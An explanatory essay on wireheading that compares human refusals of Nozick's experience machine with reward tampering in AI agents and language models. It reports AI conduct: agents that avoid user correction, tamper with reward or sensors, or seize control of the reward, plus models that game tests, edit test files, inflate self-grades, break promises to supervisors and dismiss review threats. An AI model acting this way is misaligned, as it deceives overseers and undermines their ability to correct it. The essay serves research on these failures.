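People can be biased towards the status quo without being attached to it. Weijers describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, at random, for filling in a survey. Only about 10 per cent swapped when they could, though hardly any can have become attached to their item in that time. In another study, electricity customers chose between combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent preferred the one they already had, both among those with reliable, expensive power and among those with cheap, unreliable power. This case is more like the machine, because some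 of the customers may have arranged their lives around the supply they had.

Weijers reports that people typically give a possible gain only about half the weight of an equal loss. This bias is too small to explain why Ruth refuses the wire. By her weights, she would gain 1.0 point in how she feels and lose 5.8 points in her children and work, so she would refuse even without the bias. If a surgeon had fitted the wire last week and she still loved her children, she would gain 5.8 points and lose 1.0 by having it removed. Halving the gain leaves 2.9, which is still more than the loss, so she would have it removed. A bias of this size changes the decision only when the gains are between one and two times the losses, as they may well be for a student comparing her present life with an unknown one in Monaco.

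To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to put the status quo and the things people love on opposite sides. They could assign people at random to situations like these:

| Situation | Preference for the status quo | Values formed by one's life |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake put you in the machine last night. Your family is outside. | Stay in | Leave |
| You have always lived in the machine, among real people who are also connected. Everyone you love is now leaving. | Stay in | Leave |
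| You have always lived outside. Everyone you love has moved into a shared machine where you could really meet them. | Stay out | Enter |

One night may be long enough to create a status quo, since the students with mugs had even less time. In the last situation, someone who values reality more than company would stay out because of her values, so the researchers should measure what people care about before describing any machine. They should also ask how people expect to feel afterwards, to rule out misprediction. To study wireheading, they could replace the machine in the first situation with a wire and change nothing else.

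Even this design would record only what people say. Smith argued that surveys on the machine must fail because nobody filling in a form can think and feel as she would if the choice were real. Defenders of the surveys reply that a detached person judges more rationally. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to find out what makes a life good, but it is less useful for predicting whether people would accept a real wire.

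### Whether refusals reflect disbelief or past pleasure

Hedonists have argued that people refuse the machine because they don't believe in it. A rough check against the survey figures suggests that disbelief accounts for some of the refusals but not most. Of Weijers's 66 students who refused Nozick's machine, about 22 gave reasons that ignored its rules. If we leave those students out, 77 per cent of the rest still refused. If we assume all 22 would have accepted a machine they believed in, refusals fall to 56 per cent. When Weijers ran the version with fewer practical worries, about 68 per cent refused, which is between those two figures.

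Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, tried to remove the influence of both disbelief and the status quo by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and is loved, while in the other she only experiences these things in a machine. If only feelings matter, neither life is better, yet most people seem to prefer the real one.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested a similar comparison on 81 people recruited online. He rewrote the story of Boris so that both lives would be equally happy and long, and so that Boris couldn't carry on as before. Seventy-three people chose reality for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

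The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study severely flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had partly dealt with this by reading people's explanations, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The encyclopedia's stronger objection is that choosing reality in this version doesn't require giving up any pleasure, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case reality matters too.

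Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much. Suppose that real life scores 5 for pleasure and 10 for reality, while the machine scores 10 and 0. If *r* is the share of the weight that someone gives to reality and the rest goes to pleasure:

real life = 10*r* + 5(1 − *r*)

machine = 10(1 − *r*)

A person chooses real life only if *r* is more than a third. Someone who gives reality a quarter of the weight will choose real life when both lives are equally pleasant, but the machine when it is twice as pleasant. Rowland suggests that many people are like this. It would explain why most people chose the machine for the original Boris, who was much happier there, and why so few of De Brigard's students would leave the machine for a prison. By the same reasoning, a large share of people who care about more than pleasure might still accept a good enough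 machine, though fewer would if they could also consider the harm to their families.

Matthew Silverstein (2000) offered another defense of hedonism. He argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, even the desire to live in reality, which we have because dealing with reality has usually been pleasant. If he is right, a person who refuses the machine is acting on a desire that pleasure produced, and her refusal is not evidence that anything besides pleasure is good for her.

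Silverstein could be right about where the desire comes from, but as Byrnes and Turner argue, values that grew out of reward need not be about reward. His account leaves open whether the person would be better off in the machine. It explains her refusal the same way the argument from current values does, and adds a theory of how she came to have those values.

The hedonist can still reply, as before, that people refuse because the thought of accepting is unpleasant. Nozick told his readers to disregard a few moments of distress, but they may not have managed it. The scenarios about strangers offer some evidence. Picturing a stranger in a tank should be much less upsetting than picturing oneself there, and about 12 per cent more people did choose the machine when choosing for a stranger. But even then, more than half chose reality for a stranger who had not already lived in a machine.

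## Artificial agents designed to judge outcomes by their current goals

The designer of an artificial agent can specify the rule it uses to score possible futures, whereas psychologists can only infer the rule a person uses. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares two such rules for agents that plan ahead and can alter their own reward function.

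At step *k*, an ordinary reward maximiser looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

A *current-reward-function agent* looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The symbols mean the following:

- *k* is the step at which the agent is choosing. The sum (Σ) runs over every later step *t*, from *k* + 1 to the last step, *m*.
- Sₜ is the state of the world at step *t*.
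- Θₜ (theta) stands for the settings of the reward function in force at step *t*, and Θₖ for the settings in force now.
- R(S; Θ) is the reward that a function with settings Θ gives to state S.

The formulas differ in one subscript. The ordinary agent can raise its total by improving the world or by changing the settings that will score it. The agent that judges by its current settings, Θₖ, can do so only by improving the world, because those settings are already in place when it acts. If its settings later change, it will plan by the new ones from then on.

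*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, with one that always returns 1. (A reward function can serve as a utility function.) If the agent scores the future by whatever function it will have then, it should type the command and make sure that nobody undoes it. An agent that uses its current function can foresee that it would stop trying to win after the change, so it keeps playing chess.

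The paper concludes that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects and judges them by its current utility function. Foresight matters for people too. Suppose Gandhi judges everything by his current values but fails to foresee what the murder pill would do to him. He expects to remain a pacifist, so he takes the pill for the million dollars, which he plans to give to charity.

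### How the idea developed

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who told Tomasik that the surviving AIs would be those that didn't wirehead, had worked on the problem earlier. His *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program judges usefulness by its present utility function, even when the rewrite would replace that function. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward tampering.

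Steve Omohundro (2008) argued more generally, and without mathematics, that almost any capable agent will try to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals will keep working towards them.

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) then compared several kinds of agent using a test called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent is offered more reward than it could get any other way if it makes itself unable to do anything except one default action. An agent that wants only the highest total reward should accept. If it has misjudged the offer, it will be stuck with a very low reward and no way to change that.

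Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed *observation-utility agents*, a term the AI safety researcher Abram Demski later used in his writing on wireheading. Such an agent has a utility function that scores histories of its actions and observations. While a reward maximiser predicts what number will arrive on its reward channel, an observation-utility agent predicts what it will observe and scores that with its current utility function. If it considers overwriting the function, it uses the current one to score the observations that would follow, such as a neglected chess game, and gives them a low score.

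In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proved a version of Omohundro's claim. His agent chooses an action together with the program that will choose all its later actions, and rates each pair by its present utility function. Its present program already picks the best pair by that standard, so no replacement can do strictly better. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or change the agent's program, and that the agent won't switch programs unless it gains by doing so. According to Everitt and colleagues, this shows only that at least one best way of acting leaves the program unchanged. They proved the stronger result that every best way of acting does so, at least in any respect that matters.

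In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) uses the same reasoning to explain his own behaviour. He says he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values both now. This is almost exactly the argument from current values, but it is weak evidence about people in general because it is introspection by someone who had already built the theory.

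### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through a small example in which an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step it receives

reward = (diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is either +1 or −1. By mistake, the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The settings can change in two ways. A user stands on the agent's direct route and corrects both settings if the agent passes through the user's square. Two other squares each control one setting, which flips whenever the agent steps on that square.

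Suppose that there are two rocks and one diamond, and that the goal area has room for all three. The reward per step would then be:

| In the goal area | Starting function (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | After the user's correction (rocks −1, diamonds +1) | After tampering (both +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two rocks and the diamond | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The ordinary reward maximiser can aim for any number in the table, because it can choose the column as well as the row. The highest number is 3, so the agent flips the diamond setting and pushes everything into the goal area.

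A current-reward-function agent uses only the first column at the start. Its next action depends on whether it considers that a change in its settings would change its later actions.

If it does, it can predict that visiting the user would lead it to gather the diamond, which is worth −1 under its present function. So it goes around the user and gathers the two rocks, for a score of 2. It also has no reason to tamper, because with both settings at +1 it would later gather the diamond as well as the rocks, for a total of only 1 under its present function.

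The other kind of agent plans as if it would keep acting on its current function even if the settings changed. It expects that meeting the user will not affect how many rocks it gathers, so it takes the direct route. When the user corrects the settings, its current function becomes the right one, and it gathers the diamond. If it has already pushed a rock into the goal area by then, it has to take the rock out again.

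### Why an agent that won't wirehead may refuse correction

The agent that foresees the change leaves its settings alone and avoids the user because either change would produce a later self that worked against its current goals. It can tell a harmful change from a helpful one only by scoring each with its own function, which is wrong. This is Omohundro's goal preservation, and people show it too. In erratio's example, someone whose values have been shaped by an illness may refuse the cure because of those values.

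The agent that ignores such changes is easier to correct but also easier to damage. If the shortest path to a rock crossed one of the control squares, the agent would walk over it, and it would not stop a vandal from flipping the settings. It does not seek correction either, and in the example it meets the user only because the user is in its way. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

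People seem to fall somewhere between the two designs. Quoidbach and colleagues found that people expect their values to change less than older people remember theirs changing. Someone who underestimates the change will guard against it too little, like the student who starts smoking, planning to quit at graduation. Ruth's refusal of the wire therefore depends both on her love for her children and on a fairly good forecast of what the wire would do to her.

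At each step, the second agent follows the function it has at the time, though it may look irrational because it plans on a false assumption about what it will do later. Southan and colleagues, who made the argument about the half-painted wall, would say that it doesn't fail at anything it is trying to do.

A designer may settle the matter without meaning to, through the choice of learning algorithm. Two common algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, both store a value for taking each action in each situation, but they revise it towards different targets:

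Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

SARSA: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The Alignment Forum post *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* analyses what reinforcement learning agents learn when something else can override their actions. Suppose a supervisor often stops a robot in one corridor. SARSA can take the interruptions into account, so the corridor's value falls and the robot learns to go another way. Q-learning calculates values as if the best action will always follow, so the robot has less reason to avoid the supervisor. Everitt and colleagues think that some versions of SARSA may naturally behave like the agent that foresees changes, and Q-learning like the one that ignores them.

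### What the result assumes

Everitt and colleagues derive these results from diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. In the diagram for the agent that foresees changes, its action can influence its future reward function, which influences its future actions, which influence the world that its present function scores. If this is the only route by which the future function matters, the agent's only possible reason to influence that function is to preserve it. Closing the other routes takes three assumptions:

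- *The reward function is private.* It affects the world only through what the agent does. If other agents could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- *The reward function carries no information about how the world will behave.* Otherwise the agent might change it to see how the user reacted, because the reaction could reveal something useful.
- *Reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force.* Pettigrew's Giang, who wishes he valued frivolity a little more, would break this assumption, because he cares about what he values as well as about what happens.

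The agent that ignores changes needs only the first and third assumptions to have no reason to influence its reward function at all.

Even if all three hold, the agent may still do harm. Its starting function can be wrong, as it was for the rocks. It also needs a reasonably accurate picture of the world. Hibbard agrees but thinks an agent without one would fail in simpler ways first. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

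### Agents that deceive their own sensors

An agent can leave its reward function unchanged but feed it false information. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent change anything that reaches its senses.

They first consider a reward maximiser that isn't certain the box exists. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step, since a working box delivers a reward of 1. Ignoring the box is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), even if honest work would earn the full reward in a world without the box. The agent will therefore use the box once

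*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

The agent must be more than two-thirds sure that the box works before it will choose to wirehead if honest work yields a reward of 0.5 per step, and about 91 per cent sure if honest work yields 0.9. The agent can become that sure by exploring, so a higher reward for honest work delays wireheading but doesn't prevent it.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is to observe certain things would also use the box, and so would an agent that wants to predict its observations correctly, since it could use the box to make them completely predictable. Of the four agents they compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent consistently has a reason to avoid the box, because the agent can't learn anything about the outside world from it.

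They add that a Gödel machine would not be protected. Judging by one's present function does not help, because that function may give the highest score to a convincing fake. Everitt and colleagues show this in a second version of their grid. The agent sees only the four squares ahead and to the right of it, and its reward depends on the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with pictures and then going to look at the goal area.

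Dewey's observation-utility agents are exposed to this problem, but they have a possible defence, because their utility functions can depend on what the agent did as well as what it saw. In principle, such a function could assign no utility when the agent had gone to fetch the pictures. But the designer would have to know in advance which sequences of actions deserve a reward, and could then program those sequences directly.

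Hibbard suggests scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see them while he is writing, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and he is content. A film can fill his senses with invented events without changing what he believes about the dogs. He wants them to be well, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would leave him mistaken about them.

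In one of his two worked examples, the agent can watch a switch that is either on or off. The switch holds its position for four steps and then resets at random, and the agent earns 1 at each step for predicting it correctly. An agent that keeps watching will be right on three steps out of four and will guess on the other, so it averages

(3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent replaces its view of the switch with a picture, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves its view alone.

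This example depends heavily on uncertainty. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned how the world worked would gain nothing from further observation. He also gives examples rather than a general proof. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores "90 per cent sure that the diamond is in the goal area" as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a later version of its world model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would now favour the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresaw this might resist improvements to its world model to protect its goal.

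Agents that use the delusion box need not become passive. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. In a simplified case, they argue that a reward maximiser with a delusion box should behave exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because the box already gives it all the reward it can get and it needs only to keep the box running. A capable planner would therefore look after itself, unlike the rats that died because they gave up food for stimulation.

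### Goals that refer to reward

An agent that judges by its current goals will wirehead if reward is its current goal. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, construct such an agent with the utility function

u(s) = dₛ(u′(s))

Here *s* is the state of the world, u′(s) is the reward that an honest judge would give it, and dₛ is what the agent's sensors do to that reward before the agent receives it. If the agent sets its sensors to always read 1, then u(s) is 1 however badly the world is going, so its current utility function gives that future the highest possible rating. The person in the human example who gave feeling good 80 per cent of the weight accepted the wire for the same reason.

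The remedy is a utility function that ignores dₛ and depends only on the rest of the world. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent with such a function has no incentive to tamper with its sensors. If tampering can change the score by at most a small amount, the incentive is correspondingly small. They compare the choice between the two designs to Nozick's experience machine, which a reward maximiser would enter and an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world would not.

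The current-values rule prevents wireheading in artificial agents, as in Ruth, only when their current values are mostly about something other than pleasure or reward. A designer can write down such values for chess, but nobody knows how to write down a goal like making people happy, so many proposals have the agent learn its goal from evidence.

### Agents that have to learn their goal

Agents that learn their goals seem to need the later-values rule. In Dewey's other 2011 proposal, the agent keeps a pool of possible utility functions and revises their probabilities with new evidence. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* argues that a delivery drone of this type must judge an action by the utility function it will have after the action. Otherwise, finding out what a customer wanted would seem pointless. The post says this doesn't permit ordinary wireheading, because the drone's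 rules for weighing evidence determine how its goals may change, and it can't simply overwrite them.

Everitt and Hutter show that an agent can get around those rules by faking the evidence. In their example, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is bad (−1) and a one-third chance that losing is what its designers want (+1). On its present beliefs, losing is worth

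(2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3

so it shouldn't lose. But suppose that it loses on purpose and also fixes its reward sensor at 1. A reward of 1 for losing is impossible if losing is bad, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good. Judged by the utility function it will then have, the plan is worth 1, and an agent that follows the later-values rule will choose it.

Their solution is to forbid any action that the agent expects to shift its beliefs about its goal in a particular direction. Deciding to look in the fridge, for example, shouldn't make someone more confident that there is milk in it, though seeing the milk should. Taping a picture of milk in front of her eyes would break the rule. With this restriction, the chess agent again values losing at −1/3 and chooses the neutral position. In a small simulation, the ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a faked reward,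 while the restricted agent was usually limited to states with accurate sensors. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, which leaves out most of what makes learning a goal difficult.

The agent could instead judge by its present beliefs about its goal, but then it would have a reason to avoid learning, since what it learned might lead its future self to act against those beliefs. Everitt and Hutter say that in the extreme case it would remove its own ability to learn. Armstrong (2015) likewise argues in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent's past values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process.

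Everitt and colleagues describe a design that avoids both problems in their example. The agent always aims at what the user really wants, treats this as an unknown fact, and takes the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it goes to the user as soon as it can. But it may value information too much and, for instance, interrogate people forcefully about their preferences. If its assumptions about how corrections relate to wishes are wrong, it may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

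### Whether experience can point to the right goal

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent that learns its goal from reward will probably try to control the reward. In the paper's example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box, as the designers intended, and the hypothesis that reward is the number the camera sees.

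The agent can find out which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose that it thinks the second hypothesis has only a 10 per cent chance of being true, that ordinary work earns 0.6 a step, and that 1,000 steps remain. The test costs it at most one step's reward, 0.6. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent can gain 0.4 on each remaining step, so the expected gain is about

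0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40

The agent should run the test, and the result will favour the second hypothesis, because the reward comes through the camera. From then on, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the paper. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the consequences would probably be catastrophic if the agent were capable enough to succeed.

This argument applies to a current-reward-function agent unless the agent knows what its current reward function is. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) say in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that the design is easiest to build when the agent knows this function. If the agent has to infer the function from past rewards, its current goal is divided between the two hypotheses, and the sum above, which uses only its present beliefs, still favors running the test.

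A critic could reject several of the argument's assumptions. It assumes that the agent comes up with the second hypothesis, is not strongly biased against it, gives up little by running the test, and plans far ahead. With ten steps left, the expected gain falls to 0.4, which is less than the agent might give up by running the test, so a short planning horizon would remove the incentive in this case.

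Turner's account of learning raises a deeper objection. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent tries to maximise reward and treats its experience as evidence about where reward comes from. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever thoughts preceded it, and a learner can come to care about diamonds without ever asking what produces its reward. People have the same ambiguous evidence. Everything that has ever rewarded Ruth is consistent with both "my children matter" and "a signal in my brain matters", and briefly trying the wire would help distinguish the two hypotheses. She feels no need to do so, because she isn't trying to discover what her reward depends on. The argument of Cohen and colleagues therefore applies to agents built to estimate and maximise reward, and whether training produces such agents is an open question.

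Recent theory also questions whether a rational agent should hold its utility function so firmly. A classical result says that free information about the world never has negative expected value. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends this result to learning about one's own values. According to the paper, agents that treat their utility functions as provisional do better individually and as a group. By describing their options in finer detail, they may find one that is better by every value they hold.

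This gives an agent a reason to welcome some changes that Omohundro's argument would lead it to resist. It doesn't give Ruth a reason to accept the wire, which would replace her concern for her children without teaching her anything about it. An agent could in principle accept changes that improve its understanding of its values and refuse those that replace them with easier ones. But it would have to tell the two apart beforehand, which could be hard, since the chess agent with the fixed sensor would have described its new love of losing as something it had learned.

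## Trained AI systems and the limits of the human comparison

Nobody writes down a language model's goals the way Everitt and colleagues could write down those of their agents. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict text. They then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which a *grader* scores its answers and the scores serve as its reward. The grader may be a set of tests, another model or a person. Researchers have to run experiments to find out what goals a model trained this way pursues.

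### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, set their own reward. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. They trained for 500 rounds under one of three arrangements:

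- *Control.* The reward was an outside score for the answer.
- *Honest.* The model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the outside score.
- *Self-grade.* The model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama's reward depended on its own grades for its summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, measured by how closely the summaries matched reference summaries. With outside scoring, its accuracy was about 0.20.

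Reward did not cause all of the inflation. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 under self-grading and by about 0.55 in the honest arrangement, where a generous grade gained the model nothing, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap was about 0.20 with self-grading and close to zero or negative without it. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its sums right while overrating itself, so a model can inflate its grades without abandoning the task.

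Africa and Ting also prove that inflation is the best strategy under simple conditions. If a model can always award itself 1, and honest work earns at most *r*, each step of honest work earns at least 1 − *r* less than inflation would. For example, a model whose honest summaries earn 0.2 gives up 0.8 with each summary.

This is wireheading, since the model controls the number that trains it, but it is little evidence of whether a model would refuse to wirehead. During training, each model produced a range of grades, the higher ones brought more reward, and the algorithm made high grades more likely. Olds's rats learned to press their lever in much the same way. Nobody described the arrangement to the models beforehand and asked whether they wanted it. Both models are also very small by current standards, and typing a high number is about the easiest form of wireheading.

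### Cheating, tampering and caring about reward

Larger models mostly get undeserved reward by exploiting flawed tests. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that just prints the answers the tests expect. It is easy to confuse this with altering the process that computes the reward, perhaps by overwriting the stored score. It is also easy to confuse it with caring about reward for its own sake, which would lead a model to choose reward even when it gets nothing else.

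Turner argues that when a model exploits tests, this is no evidence that it cares about reward. The cheat earns reward, so training strengthens it just as it would strengthen an honest solution, and the model need not have thought about reward. He would call a model a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose reward over completing the task when it could not have both. People might choose the pleasure of eating a pizza over an actual pizza, but not the pleasure of having children over their actual children.

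Turner cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, in stages, to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in far fewer than 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

It can be hard to distinguish exploiting a test from altering the reward process. A commenter on Turner's essay described a model that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer to return zeros. Another replied that a timer is more like a camera that feeds information to the reward function than like part of the function. Everitt and colleagues would count altering either the function or its inputs as tampering, as they did when their agent covered its view with pictures of diamonds. But we can't tell from either reading whether the model's goal was reward or just a low time.

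### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training that developers use for models they release. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the study's main result was that rewarding overt hacking during training also made models behave worse in situations unlike those they had trained on.

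*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced this in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs for each setting. Misalignment fell when the researchers fixed the flaws in the tests, and also when they used *inoculation prompting*, in which the instructions during training present the hack as acceptable. Training the model beforehand on invented documents did not give the same protection, even though the model's behaviour suggested that it had absorbed the belief the researchers wanted to implant.

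The success of inoculation prompting fits Byrnes and Turner's account of learning. The model gets reward for the same hack with or without the inoculation prompt, but what it learns depends on how it interprets its own behaviour. Similarly, someone who wins at poker by bluffing doesn't usually become a liar at home. Højmark and colleagues caution that inoculation is only a partial remedy and can still lead to unwanted behaviour.

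OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on a version of its model o3 from late in reinforcement learning and found no misaligned behaviour. But that version had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during the stretch of training studied, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. A model that becomes generally less trustworthy after cheating also hasn't necessarily come to care about reward.

### Whether models pursue what their graders want

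OpenAI's March 2026 report is more informative about how models reason. It compares versions of o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Reasoning about scoring and oversight in general also became more common, on both engineering tasks and alignment tests. In at least one test, it increased while the total length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. The model also searched its files for a grader more often. In one case it wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation".

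Such remarks are hard to interpret. Turner points out that a model may write "reward" as a loose word for doing well, or because it was trained on text describing AIs as thinking about reward. It may also pursue reward as a means to something else.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test. The user asks for one kind of number, and a tag in the prompt hints that the other kind will earn a reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model did. It didn't follow the hint when the tag had a negative name such as "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out. It sometimes followed the hint even when the instructions called this misaligned or said that a human would review its reasoning, and in some of those cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

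A model that aims to please its grader will behave the same as one that aims to please its developers, as long as the grader and developers agree. Psychologists have similar difficulty distinguishing people who mispredict their feelings from people who discount them when both make the same choice. But researchers can change a single belief in a model and see whether its behaviour changes, as Højmark and colleagues did.

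They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that users preferred the opposite. The other learned the reverse. Neither set of documents described how an AI should behave. The researchers then measured:

gap = how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it − how often it does so when the grader prefers the opposite

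A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers had first tried changing the models' beliefs about what one party wanted at a time, but the models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. They checked the improved method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It identified the right party in most cases, though the user-pleasing model sided slightly with the grader on three of the four tests.

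Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew over o3's reinforcement learning. Conflicts between other parties, such as users and European law, changed comparatively little. The researchers then tried a choice with moral weight. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

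| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so a developer who tested it only while it held that belief would have been reassured.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Another research group had trained two models that learned to edit the files containing their tests. On short programming tasks, the average gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

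The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The o3 versions also had no safety training, and o3 is no longer a recent model. But Højmark and colleagues list similar signs in newer models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell.

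### Whether this is caring about reward for its own sake

Højmark and colleagues deliberately use "reward-seeking" to cover two motives. A model may want a grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Similarly, an employee who does everything the boss likes may crave praise or just need the job. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which assesses the danger from AIs that pursue reward or something close to it, notes how much its estimates depend on whether such an AI has a slight drive for long-term power.

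In the discussion of the toy environment, one participant argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would not cheat so openly, because that would give it away. On this view, the late version of o3 was seeking only reward within the task. One of the people behind the test disagreed. He said the model had no reason to hide its cheating, since nothing in training had yet penalised it for looking bad and developers rarely retrain a model heavily over such behaviour. He concluded that nobody could tell which motive it had.

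Turner says he would be proved wrong if a system chose reward over completing its task more than 70 per cent of the time, in varied situations, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also have to have produced this behaviour, without anyone instructing or training the system to maximise reward. The o3 results don't meet these conditions. When the late version broke its promise, it did so to finish the task, and it left the reward process alone. But it also adjusted its behaviour to what it believed the grader wanted, which is more than repeating a trick that had worked before.

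Turner has corrected part of his argument. In 2022 he reasoned that a learner, like a person, would acquire other values before it knew anything about reward, and that it would learn about reward too late for reward to become its main goal. He had overlooked that a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so it may have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Pretraining may also have taught it that clever AIs always pursue reward, and it may do the same once it thinks of itself as a clever AI. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

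Some of his critics think the distinction matters little in practice. One argued that cheating on tests and pursuing reward are equivalent unless an AI can overwrite its reward, and that a deployed model usually has no reward to overwrite. Another replied that developers would need different plans for the two cases, because they could steer a true reward optimiser through its reward but would have to guard the reward process very carefully. A third thought that o3 wanted to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, and that more capable models with this motive could be dangerous for much the same reasons as pure reward optimisers.

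Another critic used the comparison with people to argue that AIs may well care about reward itself. He suggested that many people would wirehead if they could do it reliably, and that they avoid drugs mainly because drugs are a poor way to get reward. The drug statistics are compatible with this, since people who avoid cocaine may be avoiding overdoses and arrest. His suggestion fits less well with the surveys on Nozick's machine, where most students still refused after Weijers had dealt with the practical worries.

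### Byrnes's reward button

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes considers how someone might deliberately give a simple goal to a future AI that learns and plans as he thinks the brain does. The AI's reward is wired to a physical button on a wall. Someone lets the AI learn about the world, switches off its other sources of reward, and presses the button a few times while the AI watches on video. The sight of the press reliably comes just before the reward, so credit assignment attaches value to it, and the AI comes to want the button pressed.

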